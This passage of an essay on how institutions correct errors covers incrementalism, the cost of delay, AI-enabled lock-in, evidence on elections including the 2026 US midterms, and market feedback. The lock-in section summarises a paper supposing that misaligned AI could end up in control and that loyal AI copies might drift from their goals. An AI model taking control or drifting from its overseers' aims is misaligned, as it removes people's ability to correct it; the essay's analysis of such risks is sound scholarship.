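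### Trial and error as a policy

Collingridge took much of his approach from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that nobody can analyse a complex policy completely. Lindblom thought officials do better to compare a few options close to current practice, try one and revise it. He also relied on "partisans", people with a stake in the outcome, to press their own concerns, adjust to one another and notice mistakes that a central planner would miss. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) makes a similar case to regulators, arguing that science, democracy and markets all work by trying things and keeping what succeeds. Scholars have largely stopped developing the idea, which *Incrementalism*, a retrospective on Lindblom's article, calls "a spent intellectual force", but officials still make policy this way.

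Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse tried to make the method safe enough for dangerous technologies. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986) they recommended starting with strict precautions, testing the risks deliberately, and relaxing or tightening the rules as evidence came in. American officials had done roughly this with genetic engineering. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health required strict containment for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and it loosened the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur.

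Trial and error needs time for errors to appear. Asbestos workers who developed lung cancer typically did so about twenty years after they began breathing the dust. American utilities didn't allow enough time when they ordered thousand-megawatt reactors before anyone had much experience of running smaller ones. Trial and error also needs people with the money and skill to watch each trial, and when many trials begin at once, they can watch fewer of them closely. Sharing power can also slow learning. Collingridge wanted the affected groups to hold vetoes, which would prevent some mistakes but could also block the correction of others.

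Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, described the underlying choice as one between anticipation and resilience. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he defined anticipation as predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and resilience as coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He mostly favoured resilience, because a society that guards against every danger it can imagine spends money on many that never arrive, has less left for those nobody imagined, and forgoes new technologies that would have made it safer. He accepted anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew how to prevent it.

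Resilience, like Watney's case for small corrections, depends on people surviving their errors. It gives little guidance about a poorly understood danger that could do irreversible damage the first time it appears, which is what many people fear from advanced AI. Small steps may also be too slow for a problem that is already large. Genus and Stirling, who admire Collingridge, admit that this makes climate change a hard case for his approach.

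### The arithmetic of delay

Delay does more damage when harm grows quickly. If harm doubles every six months, it reaches twice its initial level after six months and 16 times that level after 24. Correcting the error after 12 months instead of 24 would mean that harm had reached only four times its initial level when the correction took effect, a reduction of three-quarters. The doubling time is an assumption, and no harm doubles for ever, but many harms from software grow this way at first because each new user costs little to add. Some AI laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, but these shorten only one part of the delay.

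Delay can also turn a reasonable correction into an overreaction. Suppose a regulator's rules are too lax by 100 units, and in each period the regulator corrects by 1.2 times the error it observes. If it observes the current error, the rules become too strict by 20, then too lax by 4. The error soon becomes negligible because each correction turns an error of *e* into *e* − 1.2*e* = −0.2*e*.

Now suppose the regulator works from figures that are one period old. The rule becomes eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − 1.2eₜ₋₁, where eₜ is the error in period *t*. The regulator does nothing in the first period, because the old figures show no error. After that it keeps correcting a problem it has already dealt with. The table shows the error in each period, where a negative number means the rules are too strict.

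| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current figures | 100 | −20 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Figures one period old | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 | 129 | −101 | −255 |

The swings grow without limit, even though the regulator is honest, its figures are accurate and it applies the same rule that worked before. When the figures are one period old, the swings eventually die out if each correction is smaller than the full observed error, so an institution that learns of its errors late should correct them in small steps.

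That advice fails if the error is also growing quickly. If the error doubles each period when left alone and the figures are still one period old, correcting by a fixed multiple of the observed error never works. A correction smaller than the observed error falls behind the growth, a larger one produces widening swings, and an equal one lets the error rise slowly. If the regulator knew the growth rate, it could solve this by forecasting the present error from the old figures and its last correction. So fast-growing harms require either fresh information or the sort of prediction that Collingridge distrusted.

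### Lock-in

These calculations assume that somebody can still make a correction. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove that possibility for millions of years. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It claims that lock-in would then be feasible but says little about how likely it is.

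Finnveden and his co-authors begin their argument with memory. Founders have never been able to preserve their intentions exactly, because written rules leave gaps and later generations reinterpret them. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that understood the founders' aims, and consult it about cases they never imagined. Keeping several digital copies would protect that mind from decay. If three copies of a piece of data each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and adding copies lowers the chance exponentially. If the copies were kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster. The co-authors consider this part of the argument solid.

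The institution would also need agents that shared its goals. Regimes often fall because soldiers or officials stop obeying, but aligned AGI could do their jobs. The three think a dominant institution would find alignment easier than AI companies do, because it would need only human-level systems and, without competitors, could use slow and expensive checks. If alignment proved impossible, they think misaligned AI would probably end up in control, so politics would not continue as usual.

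Even a loyal AI system might change its goals as it learned about the world. The institution could guard against this by resetting systems to an earlier, tested state, asking several copies to vote, or restarting the original mind to judge an important question. At the extreme, it could ban philosophical enquiry or halt technological progress. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate such drift, but is less confident about alignment and drift than about the other steps.

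Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. Large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, but AI could run on nuclear power. The institution is also assumed to have uncontested military and economic dominance. It could build loyal AI systems that outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. The only remaining threats would then be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of resources. The argument is strongest for a period of millions of years on Earth, since an institution willing to stagnate would meet few new situations that could change its values.

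The digital error correction in this argument makes it harder for institutions to correct their own errors, because a technique that removes every mistake made in copying a goal also preserves any mistake in the goal itself.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib dispute the assumption of dominance. They reply that no institution in history has had the dominance the argument requires, and that the argument doesn't explain how such an institution would arise. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights help prevent it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that rival groups might agree on a compromise and build AI systems to enforce it permanently. Goldstein and Salib answer that people can already bind themselves through contracts, elections and legislation, and they see no clear reason for anyone to want a commitment so much stronger and longer-lasting.

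This is a good reply to anyone who thinks lock-in is likely, but it doesn't refute the claim that lock-in is feasible. It also applies mainly to AGI that emerges in liberal democracies, and a government that seized power wouldn't need its rivals' agreement. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a gradual route that the reply doesn't rule out. A government could secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to secure itself for centuries, so people might not be able to see lock-in happen on any particular day. Goldstein and Salib themselves think that democratic error correction becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier, partly because future rulers may live much longer.

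Some stability helps keep errors correctable. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A constitution that protects elections but leaves policy open already does this on a smaller scale.

### Keeping governments' options open

Collingridge's advice to keep options open has become an explicit strategy for AI. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), assumes that AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to manage it. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and that governments will take years to build the capacity to provide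 it.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid overregulating now and prepare to regulate well later. They want AI companies to report on their most capable models, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and governments to test models, hire experts and help companies guard their secrets from foreign spies. They call the strategy radical because of how much they would spend on it. They think a measure is worthwhile even if it has only a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history. That reasoning works better for money than for political effort, because a legislature that devotes a session to a measure with little chance of helping has less time for a better one.

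Their best evidence concerns rules that became outdated. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have missed a model it should have covered. The governor vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, California would have needed another bill to change the threshold. An agency could have updated its own definition much faster.

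A law that forbids other laws is even harder to correct. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or to fill the gap with federal rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies can't base their plans on one forecast of AI progress, and recommends conditional controls that are regularly revised.

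Critics may fear that a government with new regulatory powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock address this concern by leaving wider emergency powers out of their proposals and relying on elected officials to supervise the agencies. A larger problem is that their strategy would make governments better informed and readier to act but do little to stop AI from becoming entrenched in the meantime. A well-staffed regulator may fully understand a harm but find that hospitals and banks can't operate without the system that causes it. Collingridge's remedies could help. For example, a government could require essential services to keep a tested alternative to any AI system they depend on, although this would cost more than the light reporting duties that Winter and Bullock prefer.

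### Using AI to correct errors faster

AI may also speed up correction. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, an online forum post, argues that AI could improve collective reasoning and coordination enough for humanity to avoid destroying itself, and suggests that this might deserve higher priority than technical alignment. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it cheaper to detect fraud, verify quality and monitor whether people keep their agreements.

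An AI model found a flaw in the HAWK signature scheme that expert reviewers had missed, which shows that AI can improve error detection. But that flaw was unusually easy to verify and act on. If a model finds a pattern of wrongful refusals in a benefits office, officials must still establish what happened, decide who deserves compensation and find the money.

Readers of the forum post raised doubts about the wider hope. One remarked that a person in 1980 would have expected the internet to improve coordination more than today's chatbots would, yet the internet made some things better and others worse. Another imagined a few well-coordinated factions, each wrong about something important and hostile to the rest. The author agreed that the plan fails if AI advances very fast, and expected adoption to be difficult in international coordination and democratic oversight. Both sides offered informed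 opinion without measurements.

AI could help an institution detect errors sooner and still leave it facing more harm, if AI also makes the harm grow faster. As a rough illustration, suppose an institution takes 24 months to correct an error, including six to detect it, and AI eliminates those six months. If the harm doubles every six months, it grows to eight times its initial level before the institution corrects the error, instead of 16 times. But if AI also makes the harm double every three months, it grows to 64 times its initial level in the remaining 18 months. To keep it to 16 times, the institution would have to finish in 12 months, saving another six in reporting the error, deciding on a change and carrying it out. These steps often have to wait for a hearing, a budget or a vote.

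## What elections correct and what they miss

Waiting for a vote delays correction, but a vote can remove a government that admits no mistake. Popper thought this power of removal was the main point of democracy. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he asked how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage", rather than who should rule, as thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*).

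Popper restated the argument in *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay for *Der Spiegel* (1987). He wrote that there are only two kinds of state, those whose people can get rid of their government without bloodshed and those whose people can't. What a state is called doesn't matter, so Britain belongs to the first kind although it is a monarchy, and the German Democratic Republic belonged to the second despite its name. Popper denied that the people rule anywhere, since governments always do. But a government that voters can remove has a strong incentive to keep them content, which it loses once it knows it is safe.

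Elections can correct errors in two ways, by replacing the people who made them and by making rulers afraid of being replaced. Neither requires much of voters. They need to know that there is a recession, for example, but not how to end it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Popper didn't assume that the public was well informed or that the majority was right.

The argument still assumes that voters notice when things are going badly and blame the right people. It also assumes that they have a better alternative to the current government, that the loser leaves office, and that someone can repair the damage. If any of these assumptions fails, a country can hold elections on schedule but correct very little.

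### What voters notice

The best evidence that the threat of removal improves behaviour comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can seek re-election. In "Electoral Accountability and Corruption" (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared first- and second-term mayors across nearly 500 audited municipalities and found that those who could run again had misappropriated 27% less.

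The audited towns were chosen by lottery, but which of them had first-term mayors was not random, and second-term mayors might steal more because they have had more practice. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and who were presumably about as able, and still found that the second-term mayors stole more.

An earlier paper by the same economists, "Exposing Corrupt Politicians" (2008), shows that voters acted on the audits. It covers 373 municipalities, some audited shortly before the 2004 elections and some shortly after. Where the auditors found two corrupt violations, publishing the report before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points in towns with their own radio station. These voters noticed the wrongdoing because auditors with legal powers had looked for it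 and others had broadcast the findings.

Voters are much worse at noticing harm that didn't happen. In "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American counties' votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief after a disaster. It gained none for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. Presidents who want votes therefore have more reason to spend on relief than on preparedness. The study was observational, and presidents may direct relief to places where they expect it to help them, but that wouldn't explain why preparedness won no votes. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes elections will reward governments for preventing an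 AI disaster.

Voters also give too much weight to the months before an election. Healy and Gabriel Lenz found in "Substituting the End for the Whole" (2014) that people mean to judge a president on economic growth over the full term, but use the final year because it is easier to recall. The bias disappeared when people saw the figure for the whole term. This kind of mistake is easy to correct if voters trust whoever supplies the figure.

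### Whom voters blame

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters can tell a government's failures from bad luck, a problem they call blind retrospection. Their most famous example is from July 1916, when sharks killed four people off New Jersey and frightened visitors away from the resorts. No president could have prevented the attacks. Yet in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) they estimate that the attacks lowered Woodrow Wilson's vote share that November by about three percentage points in the state's beach counties.

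Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reassessed the claim in 2018, using every fatal shark attack in American history and county results from presidential elections between 1872 and 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they used other reasonable statistical models. When they ran the same analysis on states and years without any attacks, they found apparent effects of similar size often enough to suggest that the original one was chance. Achen and Bartels replied that most shark attacks did no economic damage, so pooling them with the 1916 attacks would hide a real effect, and that some of the alternative models ignored the politics of the period.

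The reply is partly convincing, but it leaves evidence from only one episode in one state, which is weak support for a general claim about voters. Achen and Bartels had other evidence, including an estimate that drought and excessive rain reduced Al Gore's vote by 2.8 million in 2000. But some voters may have been judging the government's response to the weather.

How easily voters can assign blame also depends on the electoral system. Popper disliked proportional representation because it usually produces coalitions, in which no party is fully responsible for what the government does. When a governing party loses 5% or 10% of its vote, he thought, people see a dip in popularity rather than a guilty verdict, and its leader may stay in office by forming a coalition with a small party. He preferred two large parties because a clear defeat forces the loser to learn from its mistakes.

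A 1993 study by G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten gives some support to part of this. It found that voters in 19 industrial democracies punished governments for a bad economy more consistently where it was clear who was in charge. But having two parties doesn't guarantee that clarity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Popper ignored how often American voters give the presidency to one party and a chamber of Congress to its rival, which lets each party blame the other.

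### Whether informing voters helps

A research programme called Metaketa tested whether telling voters how their politicians have performed changes how they vote. Thad Dunning and a large group of colleagues coordinated seven randomised trials in six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and agreed on the combined analysis before they saw any data. In each trial, some voters received this information shortly before an election and others didn't. Six of the seven trials were completed. The pooled results, published in 2019, showed an average effect on voting close to zero, whether the news about the incumbent was good or bad.

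In one of the trials, Taylor Boas, F. Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo used flyers to tell voters in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco whether the state's audit court had rejected their mayor's accounts. In a survey about hypothetical mayors, people in the same state said they would punish a mayor whose accounts had been rejected. But the flyers barely affected how the voters who received them voted on their own mayor.

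It isn't clear why the federal audits had a different effect. They may have uncovered worse offences. A radio report also reaches the whole town at once, so neighbours discuss it and rival candidates repeat it, whereas a flyer reaches one household that may already have made up its mind. That explanation is plausible, but the trials were not designed to test it. They do show that publishing a record is not enough by itself to make voters act on it.

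Later research on the audits also reduces the credit due to elections. Ferraz, Finan and Eric Avis reported in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by 8%. They attributed most of that reduction to mayors' fear of legal action and little of it to fear of voters. Voters and prosecutors could both use the same audit report, and prosecutors could act on it without waiting for an election.

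### Alternatives, departures and repairs

Voters who notice a failure and blame the right party may still keep it in office because the other party seems worse. Popper saw this and wanted the opposition to be as strong as possible. But a strong opposition may agree with the government on the issue that worries a voter. Each person also has only one vote for a whole bundle of policies, so voters often accept a position they dislike for the sake of the rest.

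Losing governments leave office less reliably than citizens of old democracies tend to assume. The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted 544 transfers of power through elections between 1788 and 2008, against 577 through coups. He explains peaceful departures by self-interest, with losers leaving if waiting for the next election looks better than fighting. Suppose holding office is worth 100 units. A loser who has a 50% chance of winning next time, and values holding office later at 80% of holding it now, expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 units from waiting. Refusing to leave might succeed 30% of the time, but the fight would do the loser 10 units of harm, so refusing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 units and the loser does better by leaving.

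If the winner can use office to rig later elections and cut the loser's chance of winning to 10%, waiting is worth only 8, and fighting is the better choice. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why elections work best when no single victory is decisive. A loser who expected the winner to use advanced AI to lock in power would have a reason to fight that earlier losers lacked.

A new government can repeal a law or raise a benefit, but it can't bring back people who died in a war its predecessor started. Voting governments out is a sensible way to correct errors when most errors last about as long as a term of office.

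### How many supporters a ruler needs

The incentive Popper described depends on how many people a ruler has to please. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), makes that number its central variable. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as money or contracts, or can pay for public goods that benefit everyone.

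Suppose a ruler can either divide 100 units of revenue among the members of the coalition they answer to or spend it all on clean water, which is worth 1 unit to every person in the country. A coalition of 10 prefers the money, because each member gets 10 units. Once the coalition passes 100 members, each share is worth less than the water, and in a coalition of 1,000 it is only 0.1 units, so the members prefer the water. In a country of 10,000 people, the water is worth 10,000 units in total, a hundred times what it costs, but a ruler who answers to 10 people will still turn it down.

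The size of the selectorate also determines how easily a ruler can replace supporters. If the 10 come from a selectorate of 1,000 and the next ruler would pick supporters at random, a member who helps overthrow the current ruler has a 1% chance of a place in the new coalition. Defection is therefore worth about 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 units, so the ruler can pay members far less than 10 each, keep most of the money and still count on their loyalty. This is a good explanation of why dictators hold rigged elections, which give millions of people a nominal role while only a few of them matter.

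The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether the size of the coalition or something else about democracy produces the public goods. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the book's data in 2008 and found that many of its results didn't hold when they controlled better for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita's team responded with new tests that again supported the theory.

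Healy and Malhotra's findings about voters show a different limit. An American president needs tens of millions of votes, but preparedness wins none of them, even though it is a public good. A large coalition gives a ruler reason to supply the public goods that its members can see. The coalition may also shrink, since rulers would need fewer people if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials.

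### Democracy as a way of solving problems

Removing a government doesn't show what the next one should do. In *Cognitive Democracy*, Farrell and Shalizi (2012) argue that democracy also helps people find better policies. They picture the possible answers to a hard problem as a landscape with many peaks, where higher points are better answers. Each person sees only part of the landscape and easily gets stuck on a minor peak. People with different experience see different parts, so by comparing their views they can find peaks that none of them would have found alone.

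The mathematical support comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual performers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that their theorem's conditions more or less contain its conclusion. Her criticism weakens the slogan that "diversity trumps ability", but not the more modest point that people who think alike tend to miss the same things.

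Farrell and Shalizi add that a group may find a better policy and still not adopt it, because those who benefit from the present one block the change. They therefore want decision-making power to be roughly equal, and they also want direct contact between people who disagree. They think bureaucracies offer too little of either, since officials at the top design choices for people they don't answer to. Actual democracies also fall well short of both conditions, so the essay is better read as a standard for democracies than as a description of them.

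The essay is also hard to reconcile with Popper's preference for two parties, which seems to leave little room for a variety of views. Popper's answer was that ideas should compete in society at large and for influence inside the parties, while the parties either govern or keep watch on the government. That division of labour works if a party will take up an unfamiliar problem before it becomes a crisis.

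### AI in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 let voters judge the government's handling of AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. Campaigns talked about the technology industry far more than before. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that wants stricter regulation, found advertising on the subject in 136 races for federal office and state governor. In *The AI Election* (2026), it counted two advertisements mentioning Big Tech by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024.

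The clearest results concerned data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, finds that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, uses a broader definition and finds that they won 46 of 47, with 73% of about 260,000 votes.

In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote and overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. This was strong error correction because the council couldn't stop it. Voters could also reverse that one decision without replacing the council or changing party. People disagree about whether the rezoning was an error. Data centres can bring jobs and tax revenue,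 but also noise and demand for water and electricity (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

Voters supported restricting data centres more than they supported creating procedures. In ten advisory votes on whether a place wanted data centres, an average of 81% favoured restriction. Five measures that set up a process, such as a public vote on large developments, and didn't mention data centres averaged 51% support. Five measures are too few to prove much, and the average would have been 57% without one lopsided defeat in North Dakota. But most proposals for overseeing AI are procedures, so they may also get less support than restrictions on data centres.

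It is much harder to say whether AI affected the races for Congress. Lundry compares three surveys, and Mills reports a fourth by the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

| Survey | What it measured | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | about 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, paid for by OpenAI | Data centres were the most important issue | 3% |
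| Cygnal | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |

These figures are consistent, because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. The wording of the question also affects the answers. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only of those who said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. Apparently, many people will say an issue influenced them unless they are given an easy way to say it didn't.

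The election returns don't settle the matter either. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favourable to AI. That means little without the same figure for the Republicans who kept their seats. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue hurt Republicans but concedes that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left less to gain from attacking them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

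In the CBS News exit polls, described in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. They were voting for a bundle of policies, not on data centres alone. About 4 in 10 voters in the AP survey named the economy as the most important issue, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). TrueDot's respondents worried more about the effect of data centres on electricity bills (23%) than about harm from AI itself (15%). The elections are therefore good evidence that voters opposed data centres, but weak evidence that they wanted any particular policy on the safety of AI models.

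Heavy spending failed to win the most expensive contests. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, put $79 million of AI-related money into 68 congressional races, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. In a Democratic primary in New York, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while the other side spent more than $8.1 million. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show how voters judged the issue.

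Some politicians changed their position before the election, as the incentive Popper described would suggest. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser quoted by Mills, observed that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. He inferred that they were responding to public resistance, but he had not seen their private polling. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called on him to halt data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions.

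### What voters can reach

Elections work unusually well for correcting decisions about data centres, because people can see a data centre, know which council approved it, and can vote against it before construction begins. But voters will learn of a dangerous flaw in an AI model inside a company only if the company, an employee or an outside tester reports it, and they will see nothing if a safeguard prevents a disaster. The Brazilian audits suggest that inspectors with legal powers could help by choosing some of their subjects at random and publishing their findings before the vote. The Metaketa trials suggest that publication may not be enough, so the findings should also go to someone who can act on them without an election.

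Voters who worry about AI safety may have no party to turn to. Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on data centres, but the parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey, just before the election, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Few of them could have found a race in which one candidate would allow it and the other would stop it. The parties may agree because both have listened to voters, but when they share an error, voters cannot correct it by choosing between them.

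Voters will also find it harder to assign blame for federal AI policy. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that President Trump can still veto any federal legislation. Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. If no AI law passes before 2028, Democrats can blame the veto and the president can blame Congress. This division of power may still prevent bad laws, including a hasty one that would be hard to repeal. State elections offer a partial way round the deadlock. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

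The time between elections is the hardest limit to overcome. A harm that doubled every six months would grow 256-fold between one presidential election and the next. More frequent elections wouldn't help much, because governments need time to produce results that voters can judge, and voters who already overweight the final year would have even less evidence. Elected governments can instead appoint overseers who act between elections, and dismiss those who fail. Voters would then judge the government partly on whom it appointed. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, although its customers and investors can take their money elsewhere.

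## What markets correct and what they miss

Customers can stop buying from a company at any time, without waiting for an election or getting anyone's agreement. If enough of them do, the company must change or close. Markets can therefore correct a company's errors against the will of its directors, but only errors that cost the company money.

### What prices convey

Markets can respond to a problem that hardly anyone in them understands. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. For instance, a shipper knows which boat will sail half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle.

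In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises when a mine closes or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal, which gives everyone who uses tin a reason to use less. Dourado, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a commentary on Hayek's essay, stresses how much the price leaves out. A canning company needs to know that tin has become scarcer, but not why.

Goldstein and Salib argue that prices would still be necessary with advanced AI, because processing information is only half of what markets do. Markets also draw information out of people, who often can't say what they would give up for a faster train until they face a choice with a price attached. A planner could offer people such choices as an experiment, but doing so throughout the economy would more or less rebuild the market.

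Prices reflect only what matters to buyers and sellers. The price of tin rises when a mine floods, but not when the mine poisons a river, unless someone can make the owners pay for the damage.

### Replacing firms that fail

Joseph Schumpeter, another economist, thought that the most important competition came from new products and methods, which ruin the firms that depend on the old ones. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he called this process creative destruction. A rival can take a failing firm's customers without having to persuade its managers that they are wrong. Goldstein and Salib point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once looked unassailable, but neither dominates its world market today. Standard Oil declined partly because the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911.

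Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan attributed 26% of productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 to new plants opening and old ones closing. Improvements inside surviving plants contributed 48%, and the rest came from shifts in production among the survivors. In a later study of American retailing from 1987 to 1997, they found that new shops replacing old ones accounted for nearly all the growth in output per worker. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains and so were not new companies.

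More recent work attributes less growth to replacement. Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow studied American businesses from 1983 to 2013 and concluded that most growth came from established firms, mainly through improvements to their own products. They inferred this from patterns of job creation and loss rather than observing the improvements directly. But an established firm may improve its products because it fears being replaced, so these estimates don't capture the full effect of competition.

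Productivity growth is also a poor measure of whether firms correct harmful errors. A factory that saves money by dumping waste looks more productive than one that treats it, so competition may drive the cleaner factory out of business.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman described two ways a declining firm learns that something is wrong. Customers leave, which he called exit, or they stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is quick and hard to ignore, but managers can't tell from a fall in sales what they did wrong. They can learn that from a complaint, although they may ignore it if they think the customer will stay anyway.

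Exit works best when only some customers leave. If all of them left at once, the firm would collapse before it could improve, and if nobody left, it would have no reason to try. Hirschman thought a firm needed a mixture of alert customers, whose departure alerts it to a problem, and inert ones, whose continued spending gives it time to respond.

Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways performed badly even though they faced strong competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways no longer heard the complaints that might have forced them to improve. Their departure did little to alarm the managers, because the government covered the losses. He saw a similar danger in schools. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most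 likely to demand better.

An AI company could lose its best critics in the same way. A bank's engineers may notice that a model gives subtly wrong answers and switch to a competitor within days, while less expert customers don't notice and stay. Similarly, employees who resign over safety can no longer raise objections in the company's meetings.

Exit also fails if every firm has the same fault. Hirschman described customers who leave one disappointing firm for another while equally disappointed customers move the other way. Each firm's sales hold steady, so none learns of the fault from its sales. This is a danger for AI because competing developers train their models with similar methods and on much of the same text.

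### How investors respond to recalls

Investors can punish a company for an unsafe product before its sales fall. Michael Thomsen and Andrew McKenzie studied American meat and poultry recalls from 1982 to 1998 and found that a recall for a serious health hazard reduced the company's share value by 1.5% to 3%. Recalls for minor hazards had no detectable effect, which suggests that investors were judging the danger, not just reacting to bad news.

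The evidence on cars is weaker. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported in 1985 that shareholders in drug and car companies lost much more from recalls than the recalls cost. In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected errors in the car data and found little evidence of significant shareholder losses. Car recalls are common and often concern small defects, so investors may have learned to ignore them.

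Investors can react to a recall only after someone has found the fault and made it public. For meat and poultry, that person is often a government inspector.

### Where the feedback fails

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) explains that markets supply safety well when a danger affects customers quickly and visibly. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, lost its market after a series of crashes, and other manufacturers learned from them to build safer jets. A British government laboratory played an important part by finding the cause. Its engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked.

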